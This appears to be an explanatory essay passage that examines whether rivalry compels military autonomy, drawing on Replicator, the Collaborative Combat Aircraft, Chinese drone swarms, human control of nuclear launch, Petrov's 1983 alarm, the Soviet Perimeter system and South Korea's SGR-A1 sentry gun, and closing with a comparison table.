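In August 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles within two years. The aim was to keep pace with China, according to *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023). But Hicks was worried mainly about China's numbers. In the announcement, she said China's biggest advantage was mass, meaning more ships, missiles and people.

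Replicator used autonomy to make up for having fewer forces. An American force outnumbered by Chinese ships with human crews would have had the same reason to want autonomy.

By August 2025 the military had reportedly received hundreds of systems rather than the thousands the programme had aimed for, and the work passed to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. One of the programme's first purchases was the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition whose operator picks the target on a screen. Buying many "autonomous" weapons may reduce human control only slightly if an operator still picks the target for most of them.

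Bajak found little dispute in 2023 that the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years. Officials insisted that people would always be in control, while outside experts expected people to become supervisors. Three years later, the Pentagon has not publicly acknowledged fielding a new weapon of this kind.

According to Hindustan Times, the most advanced American programme is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet that flies with crewed fighters. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered two competing designs into production. It wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, at about $30 million each. By late September it had received the first two for experiments and called them "semi-autonomous". In October an F-22 pilot gave broad instructions in flight to an aircraft of one of these designs, and its software carried them out.

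Crews can also change how these jets behave without changing anything visible. One jet switched between two companies' autonomy programs in mid-flight. If China wanted to match the human role in these aircraft, it would have trouble finding out what that role was.

China has been less open about its programmes. In January 2026 state television showed one soldier controlling more than 200 fixed-wing drones. A researcher at a Chinese military university said that an algorithm let the drones plan their own routes if an enemy jammed them. Nobody outside China has verified this, and planning a route is very different from choosing whom to attack. Still, the researcher's statement suggests that China, too, sees jamming as a reason for autonomy.

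Swarm demonstrations come closest to a visible race. The United States flew a swarm of 103 Perdix drones in October 2016, and the Pentagon published the result in January 2017. A Chinese state company had already flown 67 drones in November 2016, so its swarm flights did not begin as a response to that announcement. In June 2017 it flew 119 and claimed a record. The number of drones flown is also weak evidence of what either country would let them do in a war.

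American officials have mostly justified autonomy on grounds of cost, quantity and pace. Announcing the Autonomous Warfare Command, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that cheap computing and commercial manufacturing had spread "low-cost, high-precision strike" and that the United States now needed quantity as well as quality, according to The Straits Times. The April 2026 targeting doctrine is an exception because it explicitly mentions adversaries' progress in AI. It is the best official evidence for the compulsion argument, but it only predicts a response.

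### Why do people still decide on nuclear launches?

In 2003 the US Air Force required human approval for each shot by the Army's Patriot batteries because the batteries had hit friendly aircraft, not because of anything a rival did. Nuclear weapons are a better test of whether people can stay in control when a rival leaves them very little time to decide.

A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take 10 to 15. Satellites and radars need some of that time to detect an attack, officers need some to assess it, and launching missiles in reply takes several more minutes. An American president who wanted to launch before the first warheads arrived might have less than ten minutes to decide.

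Some governments have still promised to leave decisions on nuclear use to people. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of actions critical to "informing and executing" those decisions. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 pledge is broader because it also covers the information leaders receive, but outsiders can't verify either commitment. Russia has not made a comparable joint pledge.

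Three arrangements make such promises easier to keep:

- *Warning.* Infrared satellites can see a missile's hot exhaust within a minute or so of launch, and ground radars detect the warheads later. A fault that fools one is unlikely to fool the other, so officers can compare them.
- *Survivable forces.* A first strike is very unlikely to destroy missile submarines hidden at sea. A government that has them can wait until it knows whether the attack is real, and retaliate hours or days afterwards.
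- *Procedure.* Prepared plans, codes and rehearsals shorten the steps before and after the decision, which leaves more time for judgement. Rules that require two people to act together also make it harder for one person to launch by mistake.

Survivable nuclear forces remove most of the pressure to automate retaliation, because leaders don't have to decide before an attack lands. The captain of a ship has to fire before an incoming missile hits, but a president with submarines at sea can let the missile land and still retaliate. Letting it land is a terrible choice, but a person can make it without a machine. Missiles in silos restore the time pressure, because an attack might destroy them before anyone could launch them.

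### The alarm of September 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983 when the computers reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. His job was to assess the alarm and report to his superiors, who would advise the leadership. He told them it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellite's sensors had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket flames.

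Petrov used knowledge that the computer's calculation did not include. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and he knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable. The ground radars had detected nothing. He later said that he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even.

Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a 1983 missile warning to be false, had no authority to launch, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning. He was therefore not the last barrier to a launch. American officers rejected false alarms too. The 1979 alarm came from a training scenario loaded into a live warning computer, and the 1980 alarm came from a failed computer chip. Both times, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no attack.

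These cases are good evidence that people can catch a machine's error when they have several minutes, an independent source of information and a reason to doubt the warning, but they don't show that people are always cautious. Less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, Soviet officers ordered a fighter to shoot down a Korean airliner that had strayed over their territory, and 269 people died.

### Perimeter

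The Soviet Union came closest to automating nuclear retaliation with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which went on duty in 1985. Soviet leaders feared that American missiles could kill them before they gave an order to retaliate, so Perimeter was meant to ensure that surviving forces would still receive one.

The American analyst Bruce Blair described it publicly in 1993. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it, later gave more detail:

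1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as light, shaking ground and radiation.
3. The system checks whether it has lost contact with the military high command.
4. If it finds explosions and cannot reach the high command, it gives authority to launch to a small crew in a deep bunker.
5. If the crew decides to retaliate, they launch rockets that fly over the country and broadcast the order to missiles still in their silos.

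In this account, switching the system on is a form of prior authorisation, and the crew is in the loop. The journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed Yarynich, reported that Soviet leaders had considered and rejected a version with no crew. Other accounts describe a mode that needs nobody in the bunker. Russia has kept the details secret, so the human role today is uncertain.

Even with a crew, human control might be weak. The crew would be underground, cut off from their commanders, and dependent on the same sensors that had triggered the transfer of launch authority to them. They might have more time than a president facing incoming missiles, but probably no way to check what had happened. Yarynich, however, thought Perimeter could make a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who trusted it to retaliate after their deaths would be under less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning.

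The Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared that American missiles would arrive quickly and cut the chain of command. The United States had the same fear, and from 1961 to 1990 it kept an aircraft with a general aboard in the air at all times, ready to pass on launch orders if the command posts on the ground were destroyed. It also had rockets that could broadcast those orders, but people had to send the orders. This is weak evidence that a state can decline to follow an automated rival, since the Americans had made these arrangements long before Perimeter and may not have known enough about it to respond.

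### South Korea's sentry gun

In 2003, South Korea began funding the SGR-A1, a sentry gun for its border with North Korea. Samsung's defence subsidiary and its partners had built prototypes by 2006. The gun costs about $200,000 and combines cameras, a laser rangefinder and speech recognition with a machine gun or grenade launcher. It can prompt an intruder for a password, sound an alarm, and fire rubber bullets or live ammunition.

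Accounts conflict on whether South Korea's robot gun can fire by itself. A 2008 study from California Polytechnic State University described both a fully automatic mode and a manual one. In 2010 a Samsung spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, said the robots could watch automatically but "cannot automatically fire". Both could be right if Samsung designed an automatic mode but left it out of the guns it delivered. South Korea has kept even the number of guns secret, so outsiders cannot check whether this happened.

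A shortage of soldiers gave South Korea a reason to remove the operator. Its armed forces were about half the size of North Korea's and had 250 km of border to watch. Speed was not a good reason, because the gun can detect a person at about 2 km at night, and an intruder walking at 1.5 m/s would take 22 minutes to cover that distance. A guard would have plenty of time to look, ask questions and call an officer.

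One guard in a shelter could watch several guns and still approve each shot, which could relieve much of the shortage of guards. South Korea was responding to the size of North Korea's forces. There is no public sign that North Korea had already automated its own border guns or that it later copied South Korea's.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Trigger | Who followed, and how fast | Human role | What it can show | What it cannot show |
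|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship defences | Anti-ship missiles | Rival navies, over about 30 years | Down to supervision in automatic mode | A common threat can lead rivals to similar automation | That one navy's automatic guns forced another to fit them |
| Russia and Ukraine | Jamming, loss of pilots and, in Ukraine, too few soldiers | Both, within about two years | A person usually picks the target; a few drones may pick their own | War spreads drone autonomy quickly | Who was first, or whether either side was reacting to the other's autonomy |
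| United States and China | Numbers, cost and jamming | Both had programmes before Replicator | People direct the systems shown in public | Rivalry speeds up spending and demonstrations | What either side would switch on in a war |
| Nuclear launch | Missiles that arrive within minutes | Three Western allies made a joint pledge in 2022; the US and China agreed in 2024 | People keep the decision | Survivable forces can remove the deadline | That the same remedy would protect a ship, or that states will keep their promises |
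| Perimeter | Fear of losing the leadership in a first strike | No known American copy | A small crew decides, by the best-known account | Short warning can push a state close to automatic retaliation | Whether the system has ever had a mode without a crew |
| SGR-A1 | Too few border guards | No known North Korean copy | Disputed | A shortage of people can lead to automation without time pressure | Whether the guns in use can fire by themselves |
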